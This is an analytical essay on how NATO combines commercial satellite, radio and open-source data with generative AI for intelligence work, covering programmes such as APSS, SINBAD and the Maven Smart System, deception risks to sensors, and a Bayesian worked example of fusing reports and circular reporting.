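# Commercial Sensing Data and Generative AI in NATO Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance: Uses, Deception Risks, Validation and Human Oversight

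## What is proposed, and how NATO gathers and shares intelligence

Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) is the military work of collecting information about an adversary or an area and turning it into intelligence that a commander can use. NATO's public page *Joint Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance* defines surveillance as watching a target persistently, and reconnaissance as gathering information to answer a specific military question. It describes intelligence as the finished product, which analysts make by combining, or "fusing", surveillance and reconnaissance data with information from other sources.

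Governments used to own nearly all the sensors that mattered for intelligence work. Companies now sell satellite photographs, radar images and the locations of radio transmitters, and anyone with a browser can follow ships and aircraft. In *Fusion on paper or in practice?*, a brief for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Zuber and Herr (2026) proposed that NATO combine this material with its members' own data in a shared computing cloud, where generative AI could analyze it. They also warned that commercial and public data are vulnerable to tampering and deception.

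### Who holds the data

NATO has no central intelligence agency. Each of its 32 member states produces intelligence in its own way and decides what to share, when, and with whom. The nearest thing to a central body is the NATO Intelligence Fusion Centre, which helps allies pool intelligence for the alliance's military command. Zuber and Herr credit it with better coordination but think national caveats (restrictions a state attaches to its material) and uneven trust still hold it back. NATO promotes a "responsibility to share" over the older "need to know", but concedes that this does not mean every ally will share everything.

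Nobody can enforce that responsibility. *NATO's Codification Gap* (Whitehead, 2025), a report for Finabel, an organisation of European land force commanders, notes that members have no formal duty to supply particular products or to connect their databases to NATO networks. Whitehead also blames NOFORN, a US marking that bars release to anyone who is not a US national and that US officials tend to apply by default. This matters because the United States does so much of the collecting. In the 2011 Libya campaign, it flew roughly 80% of the ISR and air-refuelling missions. Allies have shared intelligence better when a war forced them to. From 2010, a common classified network in Afghanistan let 48 NATO and partner nations share intelligence, but it served only that mission, and NATO began making its lessons permanent only in 2012. More recently, US restrictions on access to satellite data during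 crises have led European governments to seek their own capabilities, according to *Europe's push to reduce US reliance is reshaping the defense space market* (Ruitenberg, 2026).

An analyst at a NATO headquarters might use four classes of data. Organic feeds come from equipment that NATO itself owns or operates, such as its AWACS radar surveillance aircraft. National data come from a member state's own sensors, and the state usually keeps control of them even when it cooperates. *Eight NATO allies launch HALO satellite constellation initiative* (Yaylali, 2026) reported in July that the eight allies in the HALO project want to link their satellites into one large constellation while each country goes on managing its own. Commercial data come from companies, such as a radar image that a headquarters orders from a satellite operator. On 17 November, NATO and the US Space Force announced a Global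 Data Marketplace to speed up such purchases (NATO, 2026). Open-source data are publicly available, such as a video of a harbour that a passer-by posts online. These classes can overlap. For example, NATO's APSS programme deliberately pools national and commercial satellite data.

In practice, the classes differ in how much the user can demand of a source and find out about it. NATO's *AJP-2*, the alliance's basic intelligence doctrine, distinguishes sources that an intelligence staff can task directly from those it cannot, and advises caution with people who volunteer information, because they have no reporting history to check. An AWACS crew can be tasked directly, while the passer-by with a phone is a volunteer. A company falls in between. It takes orders, but the UK Ministry of Defence's *Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance* (2023) notes that its contract may restrict the hours,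 places and missions, and that law or policy may keep it out of some targeting work. Paying for data also does not settle who may see it. A NATO official said in May that the 32 allies share commercial data through exceptions and workarounds, according to *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* (Wentling, 2026).

### One request, from question to answer

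Zuber and Herr count at least seven cuts to undersea cables in the Baltic between November 2024 and January 2025. If another cable failed on a cloudy winter night, a commander would want to know which ships had crossed it and whether one of them had dragged an anchor. NATO doctrine divides the procedure for answering such questions into direction, collection, processing and dissemination. The British version, which adds detail to NATO's, lists the steps as task, collect, process, exploit and disseminate.

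The request goes first to collection managers. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, they check that it comes from someone with the authority to ask, that no earlier report or planned mission already answers it, and that it is precise about place, time and the kind of signal a sensor might pick up. They rank it against the commander's priorities, then break it into things a sensor can observe. "Which ships crossed the cable?" might become an order for all ship tracks within ten kilometres of it between midnight and six, a radar image of the same water, and a close photograph of each suspect at its next port. There are never enough sensors, so some requests go unanswered and others go up to a higher headquarters or across to a neighbouring one. In NATO that often means asking a member state, which may refuse.

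Collection comes next, and here the choice of sensor decides what the commander can learn.

The ship tracks come from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), the radio broadcasts in which ships report their identity and position. Ships of 300 gross tonnage or more on international voyages must carry an AIS transponder, according to *AIS transponders*, a page from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. AIS therefore covers most of the cargo traffic over the cable and identifies each vessel. Because ships report this data themselves, a crew can switch the transponder off or enter a false identity. When a track ends, an analyst cannot tell from the track alone whether the ship left the area or stopped transmitting.

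Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) does not need the crew's cooperation. The satellite sends microwave pulses towards the surface and records when each echo returns and how strong it is. The echo's strength sets the brightness of each pixel, as Alaska Satellite Facility's *SAR* explains, and the pulses pass through cloud almost undisturbed because their wavelength is longer than a droplet. The radar supplies its own illumination, so it works equally well by day and night. *Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery (NRCS)*, from the US ocean and weather agency NOAA, gives resolutions from under a metre to 100 metres, depending on the satellite and its mode. On this night, SAR may be the only satellite imagery that shows hulls. But a hull appears as a bright patch without colour or a painted name, and NASA cautions that radar images are not straightforward to interpret. One reason is that the radar looks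 sideways instead of straight down.

Optical imagery is photography from orbit or from an aircraft. It shows shape, colour and deck cargo, which is often enough to tell a ship from others nearby, and a close aerial shot might show a missing anchor. It needs daylight and a clear sky, so here it cannot be collected until morning.

Radio-signal data come from receivers that pick up transmissions such as those from a ship's navigation radar. Analysts compare a signal's features with a database of known signatures to identify the equipment that sent it and sometimes who operates it. The receivers will still detect a ship that has turned off its AIS but kept its radar running, though not a ship that transmits nothing.

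All four also have gaps in time. A satellite that passed at two in the morning cannot show what happened at four, and none of the four sensors records a motive. British doctrine therefore recommends "layering", which is pointing different kinds of sensor at the same target, and "cueing", which is using one sensor's detection to direct the next.

Processing turns raw signals into a usable form, so that echoes become an image and radio messages become a line on a chart. Exploitation then interprets the result, and the UK Ministry of Defence describes two parts of it. Entity extraction identifies what is there, such as a vessel about 180 metres long moving at three knots. Contextual analysis then works out what that means, for example that the vessel slowed down over the cable, which ships on that route do not normally do.

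Under NATO doctrine, an evaluator grades the source and the information in each item separately. The source gets a letter from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), or F if nobody can judge its reliability. The information gets a number from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), or 6 if nobody can judge its truth. A probably true report from a usually reliable source is therefore graded B2. The evaluator must not let one grade influence the other, because reliable sources are sometimes wrong and unreliable ones are sometimes right.

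The analyst then fuses the graded items into one assessment and sends it to the commander. Under British doctrine, the result should be traceable to its source. This matters because if three agencies pass on the same report, the analyst can mistake it for three separate confirmations. NATO doctrine calls this circular reporting.

### Which steps a model could take over

A detection model learns from labelled examples to mark one kind of object in an image, such as a ship or an aircraft, usually with a confidence score. Such models suit entity extraction, and armed forces are already buying them. Adamowski (2026), in *Germany, Poland tap SATIM to analyze military satellite imagery*, reported in November that Poland's military had ordered software from the Polish company SATIM to analyse SAR images automatically. In the cable case, a detection model could mark every ship in the radar image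 within seconds, and ordinary software could then list the ships that match no AIS track.

A large language model (LLM) learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and with further training it can summarise, translate, answer questions and draw inferences. It could compare the commander's request with thousands of earlier ones during tasking, and draft the report in several languages at the end of the cycle. According to Just Security, a US law and policy journal, LLMs can also already combine information from several sources. This is contextual analysis, where a mistake is more serious than a clumsy translation.

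A vision-language model (VLM) accepts images as well as text. An analyst could give it the radar image and ask which ships are close to the cable and what they might be doing. It answers in sentences, which are harder to check than a detection model's boxes because one sentence can mix what is visible with what the model has inferred.

These models' training data does not include the latest reports, such as a cable that arrived last night. In retrieval, software searches a database for relevant documents or images and adds them to the model's input. The model then writes its answer from them, ideally with references that a reader can follow. The search may still miss a crucial report. Air University's *Trustworthy Integration of Large Language Models*, by two US Air Force staffs, describes retrieval as a powerful way to summarise long documents. It also warns that LLMs are prone to inventing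 sources, losing material when the input is too long, and hallucinating, which means stating something the inputs do not support.

Another, less obvious hazard is that the model may leave out the grades that show a commander how far to believe each report. For example, a search might return a B2 radar report and an E4 rumour from a sailors' forum, and the model might blend them into one fluent paragraph without either grade.

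An edition of NATO doctrine that takes its terms from a 2015 glossary states that there is "no substitute for the experience and judgment of the analyst" at this stage of the work. Practice has since changed. The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it* describes AI as speeding up parts of the intelligence cycle, including the analysis of full-motion video, while the rest is modernised unevenly.

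### The Atlantic Council proposal

Zuber and Herr argue that NATO has enough sensors but lacks speed, integration and trust, because data sit in national systems and allies share them selectively. They propose a cloud, meaning computing power rented on demand instead of run on one's own servers, with common technical standards for all 32 allies. Each state would keep ownership and control of its data. The shared infrastructure would provide common processing and standard tagging, and would let a state share an image with some allies but not others. Zuber and Herr regard NATO's adoption of MSS NATO, an AI-enabled platform, in April 2025 as a turning point. They want the core of the cloud working by 2027 and the full transition complete by 2029, a year ahead of the present target.

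Most of the brief is about this infrastructure, with little more than a paragraph on generative AI. There, Zuber and Herr argue that a trusted cloud could fuse commercial sources with the allies' own capabilities and organic NATO feeds, and that generative AI could offer "more effective machine reasoning over large and rapidly changing datasets".

Zuber and Herr give three reasons, of which speed is the main one. Ukraine's Delta system, which merges satellite, radar and drone data into one picture, cut the time from detecting a target to engaging it from about 72 hours to about two minutes, and they credit the fusion of sources rather than any single sensor. This before-and-after comparison comes from an army at war, so it cannot separate the effect of fusion from that of other changes, such as having more drones near the front. Still, NATO doctrine has long held that 80% of the intelligence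 on time is better than all of it too late. The second reason is cost, since buying images can be cheaper than building satellites. The third is redundancy, since a second supplier can cover the same harbour if the first one fails or an ally withholds data. Zuber and Herr offer no trial or cost figure for either of these.

I would not lean too hard on the premise that sensors are plentiful.

Whitehead cites reviews of the Libya campaign that found a shortage of ISR aircraft and other assets, as well as poor sharing. The claim that NATO has plenty of sensors is much stronger when US assets are counted. If sensors are scarce, commercial data matter more than the brief suggests, and so does whether NATO can trust them. A shared cloud also cannot fuse data that a state declines to upload.

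Zuber and Herr write that commercial and open-source data are vulnerable to "manipulation, misinformation, and adversarial deception", so NATO needs rigorous validation and human oversight. They also say that generative AI is in its "commercial infancy" and that building an LLM into a working system takes time, experience and a tolerance for failure. Yet none of their five recommendations sets out how to validate incoming data or who should review a model's output. The safeguards they do specify, such as control of encryption keys and verification of access, protect data inside the cloud but cannot show that an image was accurate when it arrived.

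Amazon Web Services, whose cloud customers include NATO, supported the brief, as the acknowledgments disclose. The Atlantic Council requires donors to accept its independent control of content and conclusions. Some of the advice would suit a large American supplier, notably the faster move to the cloud and the argument against judging risk by a server's location. But Zuber and Herr also ask for open standards, tested arrangements for moving to a competitor, and a mix of large and small providers, which would not obviously suit such a supplier. The funding is a reason to look for independent evidence on the benefits of the cloud. It matters less for the warnings about false data, which do little to help sell cloud services.

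### Manipulation, misinformation and deception

The brief names these three dangers together and does not define them. One ship over the broken cable is enough to tell them apart.

Manipulation is interference with the data, such as editing the radar image to remove the ship or broadcasting false AIS positions that place it forty kilometres to the north. Misinformation is a false statement, whether or not anyone meant to mislead. For example, a dock worker might mistake the ship for its sister vessel and post the wrong name, which a news site then repeats in good faith.

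NATO defines deception as manipulating, distorting or falsifying evidence to mislead an adversary into reacting against his own interests. The ship's operator might send a second vessel to loiter over the cable with its AIS on, while the ship that damaged the cable leaves without transmitting. The analyst would then accuse the wrong ship, even though every image of the decoy is authentic and every position it reports is correct.

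The categories overlap, since a false AIS track can be part of a larger deception, but they need different checks. Examining a file and its provenance (the record of which sensor produced it and who has handled it since) may expose an edited image, and tracing the dock worker's post to its origin may expose the mistake. Neither check helps against the decoy, because nothing in the data is false. Only another source, or an analyst who questions why a saboteur would broadcast his name, is likely to reveal it.

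So the commander with the broken cable has reason to ask four questions before relying on an AI model's fused answer. Does combining the radar image, the AIS track and the harbour video make the answer more accurate, or only make it sound more certain? Can anyone catch a fake before it reaches the model? Is the model's reasoning reliable when an adversary has deliberately made the sources conflict? If the answer is wrong, will the reviewing officer notice?

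## What NATO has bought and put into service

NATO already has several parts of the system that Zuber and Herr propose. Its headquarters can order satellite images from allies and companies, and thousands of its staff use an AI platform on its classified network. Other parts exist only as pilots or plans. Most public information about them comes from NATO, the officers who run the programmes, or the suppliers, all of whom have reason to present them favourably.

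| Programme | What it provides | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| APSS | Data from national and commercial satellites | Operating since December 2025, at initial capability |
| SINBAD | Automatic alerts when a watched site changes | Running as a pilot |
| MSS NATO | Software that connects command systems and runs AI models on their data | Operating, with full security accreditation since June 2026 |
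| Global Data Marketplace | A single route for buying commercial space data | Open to suppliers; NATO expects to place its first orders by the end of the year |

### Satellite data without NATO satellites

APSS pools data from national and commercial satellites and includes no NATO-owned satellites. NATO calls the result a "virtual constellation" named Aquila. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NATO Signs First Contract for Its Largest Space Program Ever* put the programme's value at $1 billion over five years. That was a 2024 estimate, so it does not show what the states have spent.

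Sources disagree on when the APSS programme was launched and how many states participate. The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which buys and runs much of the alliance's shared technology, gives late 2022 and 18 states in its announcement *The Alliance Persistent Surveillance from Space (APSS) programme reaches Initial Operational Capability* (2025). Air & Space Forces Magazine gives early 2023 and 17 states, while GovConExec (2025) counts 19 states.

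The first contract to become public went to Planet Labs, an American company with around 200 satellites. Planet agreed to supply images for tracking foreign forces, watching military infrastructure and filling gaps in other intelligence. The images are unclassified, so allies can share them without first negotiating access to classified material. NCIA refers to "first commercial contracts" in the plural, but its announcement does not name the suppliers.

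APSS reached initial operational capability on 4 December 2025, meaning a first usable version was in service. Allied Command Operations (ACO), which runs NATO's military operations, can now order satellite data as part of its normal intelligence cycle and receive them on its own networks. In the cable case, a collection manager should be able to look for the radar image through APSS instead of asking each ally in turn. NCIA and the officers it quotes call the data timely and reliable but give no delivery times or error rates.

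Turkey is building two high-resolution satellites that will contribute to APSS, under contracts worth more than $300 million, according to Breaking Defense's *Eight NATO allies to create new satellite mega constellation* (2026). NATO has also planned a central store for space data, the Allied Exchange Environment (AXE). Breaking Defense's *NATO investing 728M in new space capabilities including a new data lake* (2025) reported that APSS would deliver finished intelligence into AXE, which would support applications such as the Maven Smart System. This would connect commercial data with generative AI, as Zuber and Herr want. Both accounts of AXE date from before APSS began operating, so they show only what was planned.

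### How SINBAD turns daily images into warnings

Few headquarters have enough analysts to look at every image of every Russian airfield every day. SINBAD, short for Smart Indicators and Warning Broad Area Detection, uses software to select images for analysts to review. Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command responsible for modernising the alliance's forces, describes the system's main parts.

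NATO first picks the places to watch, such as garrisons, ports, airfields and supply depots in Russia and Ukraine. Planet's satellites photograph them daily, and radar satellites can help when cloud blocks the view. Software then looks for differences between new and older images. SINBAD holds more than nine years of past data, which can show what is normal for a site, such as how many trucks usually stand in a garrison's yard in March. If the yard suddenly fills up, or someone starts building next to it, the software sends an alert. An analyst then opens the images and works out what the change means.

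These alerts can be no more recent than the last daily image, although Allied Command Transformation describes them as arriving "in real time". If the software is set to react to every parked lorry, analysts will soon start ignoring it, but if it is set to react only to large changes, it may miss a slow build-up.

Decoys are a harder problem. If an army parks a hundred dummy tanks in a yard, SINBAD will correctly send an alert, but only an analyst can tell that the tanks are fake.

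SINBAD went from idea to implementation in two months. Allied Command Transformation credits it with supplying "independently verified information", but the command's *NATO’s Two Strategic Commands Help Field SINBAD to Assess Commercial Monitoring* (May 2026) describes it as a pilot to find out whether the models and alerts are useful, and explicitly not as a finished capability. This more careful description is the one to rely on. NATO puts an existing product into use and improves it in short cycles, a method that Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads the command, described there as "not a requirements-centric approach". This is a sensible way to learn quickly, but it may also mean that nobody set a pass mark in advance, such as the share of alerts that must point to something real. Neither account gives such a figure.

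### A strategy and a marketplace

SINBAD fits NATO's wider Commercial Space Strategy of 2025. According to Allied Command Transformation's summary, the strategy calls for faster adoption of commercial products, closer work with industry, and more use of commercial capabilities in planning. The strategy itself includes no purchases.

In August 2025, NCIA asked companies about an online marketplace for APSS on which NATO could "rapidly request, compete and procure data and services" (DSEI, *NATO issues RFI on Space Data Marketplace*, 2025). By contrast, the Global Data Marketplace that NATO and the US Space Force announced on 17 November 2026 is mainly for space domain awareness, which means knowing what is in orbit and what it is doing (Felstead, *NATO Edge 2026*, 2026). At least to begin with, a typical customer would be a headquarters that wants to know where a foreign satellite is, rather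 than one that wants a photograph of a harbour.

By the launch, 222 companies from 17 allied nations had joined. NATO does not expect to place its own first orders until the end of the year, but one sale has already been announced. EconoTimes' *HawkEye 360 Secures NATO Space Intelligence Order Through New Marketplace* (2026) reported that Luxembourg's Directorate of Defence had chosen the marketplace for an order with HawkEye 360, which detects and locates radio transmitters from orbit. The data will go to NATO's Space Theatre Component. HawkEye 360 did not disclose the order's price, its duration or the signals it covers, so it is unclear whether the data would help find a ship that had switched off its AIS.

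The American marketplace on which NATO modelled its own is better documented. It has operated since 2020, and the same company, Bluestaq, runs both. *National Security Space* (2026), an audit by the US Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the Space Force's main buying unit spent $76.8 million there between January 2023 and September 2025. The purchases included surveillance as well as data about orbit, so NATO's version could broaden in the same way.

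GAO also reports that the US Defense Department generally buys a licence to use commercial data rather than the data themselves, and that the price tends to rise with the number of people, organisations or countries that need access. A NATO headquarters might save money by licensing an image for five allies, but then be unable to include it in an intelligence picture shared with all 32. Felstead reports that NATO will retain "data ownership and control" in the library that stores its purchases. If NATO's licences resemble the American ones, this must mean control of the library more than ownership of every image in it.

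Some Space Force officials told GAO that they had hesitated to use commercial data because of licence costs, restrictions they believed applied, and doubts about long-term access. GAO concluded that a working group that coordinates purchases could have resolved many of these problems, but the officials were not members. GAO examined what the department bought and the obstacles it faced, but did not check whether the data were accurate.

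### The Maven Smart System

NATO bought MSS NATO from the American software company Palantir on 25 March 2025. According to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), the purchase took six months from the stated requirement and was among the fastest in the alliance's history. It was quick partly because the allies agreed to buy from a single source without holding a competition, an agreement reported in Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* (2025). Vandier later defended the choice in an interview, saying that buying a product the United States already used was the quickest way to meet an urgent need (summarised in The European Conservative's *Europe Has No Rival to Palantir’s War AI, NATO Says*). NATO and Palantir did not disclose the price.

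The software mainly connects systems that could not previously exchange data. A staff officer can look up a friendly unit's supplies, targeting data on an adversary and social media reports of local unrest in one place, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). Before, this could take hours or days of searching through incompatible databases. Putting open-source material beside military data in MSS NATO is convenient, but it brings all the problems of grading that NATO's doctrine tries to manage.

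Users can run AI models on these data. Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) names the French company Mistral AI and the American company Meta as suppliers, with more models planned. It does not name the models or their versions. This makes outside research hard to apply, because results for one Mistral model may not hold for another.

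The officers in charge want MSS NATO to do more than answer questions. Colonel Arnel David, the US Army officer who directs NATO's Task Force Maven, told an audience in June that his team was connecting a "multinational sensor-shooter kill chain", according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026). A kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. AFCEA's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* reports that his head of AI, Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, said machines must pass data directly to one another and people can get involved "only" when they have to, while keeping enough control to change the outcome if a fight goes badly. Lubecke's remarks describe where he thinks warfare is heading and do not establish that NATO has connected MSS NATO to weapons in this way.

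MSS NATO reached what NATO calls "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026. Four days later, NCIA confirmed in a letter that it met all of ACO's requirements, though NATO's announcement does not list them. Separately, NATO's Security Accreditation Board cleared it to run on the classified network for both real missions and exercises. Reports have since used several names for this milestone, and Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* still referred to an "initial" capability on 30 November. The official wording is the most informative because "technical" suggests that the software is complete while the staff may still be learning to use it. Forces News reported that everyone in ACO could now use MSS NATO, but David complained of a "frozen middle" of officers who would rather keep using PowerPoint.

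Figures for its use are approximate. AFCEA reports more than 10,000 users but doesn't say how many log in regularly. In June, David reported 15 connected systems and just under 50 new applications. *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a post in which David counted more than 50 applications built during 2025. Soldiers and other NATO staff build many of these applications.

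Wide use and security accreditation do not show that a system is accurate. Accreditation assesses whether the system protects its information, and ten thousand people can use a system that is often wrong, particularly if they have no easy way of finding out. Wide use also makes each mistake more serious, because several headquarters may act on the same false picture.

### Who controls the software

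Palantir is an American company, and several European governments do not want their armed forces to depend on it. David responds that NATO has "full sovereignty" over MSS NATO. He told AFCEA that NATO owns the data, keeps them on its own servers in its own data centre, and controls every software update. Lubecke added that the system applies the restrictions states place on their intelligence. Fiona Bradley of Palantir said that NATO owns the software, NATO staff operate it, and Palantir does not own or trade its customers' data.

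These sources are interested parties, but their claims are specific and, if true, answer the fear that Palantir could read or sell NATO's secrets. The claims do not show how long NATO could manage without the company. David himself said that Palantir's engineers provide the software and system models on which NATO staff build, so NATO could struggle if those engineers stopped fixing faults, even if it owned every server.

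In *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise*, Ruitenberg (2026) reports that General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the French Army staff, asked whether allies should adopt Maven "blindly". The French alternative, Arcadia, comes from Mistral AI, Safran.AI, Thales and Airbus. Justel also argued that Maven lacked built-in support for Federated Mission Networking, the NATO standards that let allied systems work together. Palantir replied that it complied with the "principles" of those standards and was working towards official certification, so it was evidently not yet certified in June. A spokesman for NATO's military headquarters said that Maven works with other systems and that nations may choose their own.

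In the Netherlands, the pressure to replace Palantir comes largely from parliament. Desmarais (2026) reported in *Why are European governments reevaluating their agreements with US defence tech contractor* that Derk Boswijk, the state secretary for defence, said in June that a "fully fledged alternative" must be available within two years. The Dutch have used Palantir since 2010, on what Boswijk called a very limited scale. In October, Jagtenberg and Struijs (2026) asked for a concrete timetable in *Motie van het lid Jagtenberg c.s. over een concrete tijdlijn*. Later that month, The Hague Insider's *Netherlands aims to replace Palantir with sovereign military AI system by 2028* (2026) reported that the ministry's target was mid-2028. Another member of parliament asked whether the ministry had meanwhile been running a trial with a view to buying Maven, though the question does not prove that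 it had.

A European replacement could also create a dependency. France and Germany agreed in July to explore a shared military "digital backbone", with Arcadia as one starting point. By September, German officials were worried about swapping an American dependency for a French one, according to TNW's *Berlin fears France’s Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports*, which cited Politico's account of internal government notes. The European Commission also decided that Arcadia did not qualify as a defence project of common interest. In November, The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives* reported that some officials still said Europe had no exact equivalent to Palantir in scale and experience.

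NATO needed a working system quickly, and it is hard to name another it could have bought in 2025. NATO would still be wise to test, before a crisis, whether it can keep the software running without Palantir's help. But changing suppliers might not make the answers much more reliable. Mistral's models already run on MSS NATO, and Mistral is helping to build Arcadia, so an analyst who moved from one platform to the other could meet the same errors.

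### What the exercises tested

MSS NATO first appeared in a NATO exercise, STEADFAST DETERRENCE, in May 2025. NATO planned to demonstrate it that summer at the Coalition Warrior Interoperability Exercise, where allies check that their systems work together, but not to test it officially alongside other systems. An official told Rozouvan that the reasons were technical. According to the Joint Warfare Centre (2025), which runs NATO's largest command exercises, David described STEADFAST DUEL, later in 2025, as ACO's "first real test" of the technology. He was speaking before the exercise, so his comment doesn't show how the technology performed.

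The fullest public account concerns STEADFAST DETERRENCE 2026, a nine-day exercise set in the Arctic and the High North that ended on 13 May. About 8,000 people took part. The Joint Warfare Centre (2026) reported that all of ACO's headquarters used MSS NATO to follow events and make decisions, as did nearly 550 people involved in running the exercise. Major General Ruprecht von Butler, the centre's commander, said that the capabilities tested had automated "scripting and opposition forces responses".

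Scripting means writing the events that players must react to, such as a report of a damaged port. Opposing-force responses are the imaginary enemy's next moves. Automating this work could save the organisers a great deal of time. It is an easier job than intelligence analysis in that the output has to be plausible but does not have to be true of a real enemy.

In its public accounts of these exercises, NATO gives no figures for how often MSS NATO's answers were correct and mentions no test in which someone deliberately fed it false data. NATO may have run such tests and kept them secret, because the results would show an adversary which tricks work.

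An exercise would be a good place to test whether forged data misleads the staff, because the organisers write the scenario and know where every simulated ship really is. They could add a few forged radar images and false AIS tracks, let the staff work as usual, and count how many of the fakes reached the commander as fact. If a second team worked from the same material without MSS NATO, the organisers could also see whether the software made the staff easier to fool.

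## How combining sources can strengthen or mislead a judgment

NATO has published no error rates for its fused intelligence, but probability theory can show how much confidence to place in reports that agree. That depends largely on whether the reports could all be wrong for the same reason.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the correct way to revise a belief when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A 10% chance corresponds to odds of 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. The odds before the new evidence are called the prior odds, and the odds after it are called the posterior odds.

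The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio. This is the probability of getting that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. Bayes' rule then takes a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however striking the evidence looks. For example, a photograph of trucks in a garrison's yard is poor evidence of a coming attack if the yard is always full of trucks.

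The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes sensor fusion as "a precise algebra over beliefs and likelihoods". Software can combine reports from several sensors by multiplying the prior odds by one likelihood ratio for each report. This is correct only if the reports are conditionally independent, which means that once the truth is fixed, an error by one sensor does not make an error by another more likely. Two satellites that both photograph a real ship meet this condition unless the same decoy would fool them both.

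### A worked example

This example and its numbers are invented. A commander wants to know whether an air defence unit is at a certain site. Before any reports arrive, an analyst puts the chance at 10%. Each of three sensors reports the unit with probability 0.80 if it is present and 0.16 if it is absent, so each positive report has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.16 = 5.

One positive report turns odds of 1 to 9 into 5 to 9, which is a probability of 5/14, or about 36%. Three independent positive reports multiply the odds by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, which gives odds of 125 to 9 and a probability of 125/134, or about 93%.

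Now suppose that all three reports derive from one satellite image. A company sold the image to two allies, and a news site then published it. The reports contain only one observation, so the analyst should multiply by 5 only once, which gives a probability of 36%.

Often the analyst will not know which of these situations applies. If there was initially a 50% chance that the three reports would share an image, the probability that the unit is real is about 47%, well below the midpoint between 93% and 36%. It is lower because agreement is a sign that the reports may share a source. In this example, three readings of one image always agree, while three independent sensors all detect a real unit only about half the time.

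Deception changes the calculation again. Suppose that when the unit is absent, there is a 10% chance that an adversary has staged signs of it, such as dummy launchers, which trigger each sensor at the same 0.80 rate as a real unit. We can then count how many of 10,000 such sites would produce three positive reports.

| What is at the site | Number of sites | Chance of three positive reports | Sites with three positive reports |
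|---|---|---|---|
| The unit | 1,000 | 0.80³ = 0.512 | 512 |
| Staged signs only | 900 | 0.80³ = 0.512 | 461 |
| Neither | 8,100 | 0.16³ = 0.0041 | 33 |

All three sensors report a unit at 1,006 sites, and a unit is present at 512 of them. The probability that a unit is present when all three report one is therefore about 51%, even though the sensors have not changed.

More reports of the same kind hardly help. Each one makes an honest false alarm less plausible, but real launchers and dummies are equally likely to produce it, so it cannot distinguish between them. Without the possibility of deception, a fourth and fifth report would raise the probability from 93% to almost 99% and then to 99.7%. With that possibility included, they raise it from 51% to 52% and then to just under 53%. Further reports exposed to the same deception cannot raise it above about 53% (1,000/1,900), because ruling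 out every honest false alarm would still leave 1,000 real sites and 900 staged ones.

That ceiling depends on how often the adversary stages an empty site. If the chance is 1% instead of 10%, the ceiling is about 92%, and if it is 30%, the ceiling is about 27%. With enough reports, the answer therefore depends almost entirely on this chance, which none of these sensors can measure.

Suppose the analyst has a fourth sensor that the deception does not reach, such as a receiver that listens for the unit's own radar. It has the same error rates as the others, and dummy launchers do not transmit. A positive report from it multiplies the odds of 512 to 494 by 5, giving 2,560 to 494, or a probability of about 84%. Even if the sensor were only twice as likely to report the unit when it is present as when it is absent, a positive report would raise the probability from 51% to about 67%. *Principles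 of Robot Autonomy* notes that a noisier extra sensor can help to detect faults, though probably only modestly. The effect is larger in this example because the first three sensors share a weakness.

These results assume that the prior and the error rates are correct, and that the sensors err independently given what is actually at the site. They also assume that the adversary does not try to hide a real unit and that the staging works equally well on all three sensors, though in practice a decoy might fool a camera more easily than a radar.

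### How networks count the same evidence twice

In the example, the analyst could ask where the three reports came from. The origin is harder to trace when headquarters exchange finished estimates, because many people may have handled the original evidence.

Julier and Uhlmann's patent, *Method and apparatus for fusing signals with partially known independent error components*, describes how combining reports could mislead a military network. A photo-reconnaissance unit reports an ambiguous feature in a photograph. A second unit, which estimates troop positions, thinks the feature could be a tank battalion and sends out a low-confidence warning. The warning changes form as others relay it, and it eventually reaches the photo-reconnaissance unit, which does not realise that the warning came from its own photograph. The unit checks its pictures, finds a matching feature and reports a tank battalion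 with high confidence. The second unit takes this as confirmation and calls for an aggressive response.

Each unit's step looks reasonable, but nobody has made a second observation. NATO doctrine warns about this kind of circular reporting, which would happen sooner on a faster network.

The same mistake makes a position look more precise than it is. Suppose two headquarters hold copies of one estimate of a ship's position, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical error) of 10 metres. If each treats the other's copy as independent evidence, both will calculate a new standard deviation of 7.1 metres. If they repeat the exchange three more times, the figure will fall to 5, 3.5 and then 2.5 metres, even though no one has observed the ship again.

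Engineers call this "data incest" or "rumor propagation". The exact remedy is to remove the information the two estimates share before combining them. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) explains that this requires tracking each new piece of information through every earlier exchange. Special data structures can do this fairly easily if the network branches like a tree or if every member has a direct two-way link to every other, but real alliance networks rarely have either structure.

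Sometimes a recipient cannot exactly remove the information that two estimates share, however carefully it keeps records. *Online Reputation and Polling Systems* (2015) gives an example in which two agents exchange estimates over several rounds. At the last step, the recipient combines two incoming estimates and subtracts an earlier one that both contain. If the recipient never received that earlier estimate directly, it cannot do the subtraction.

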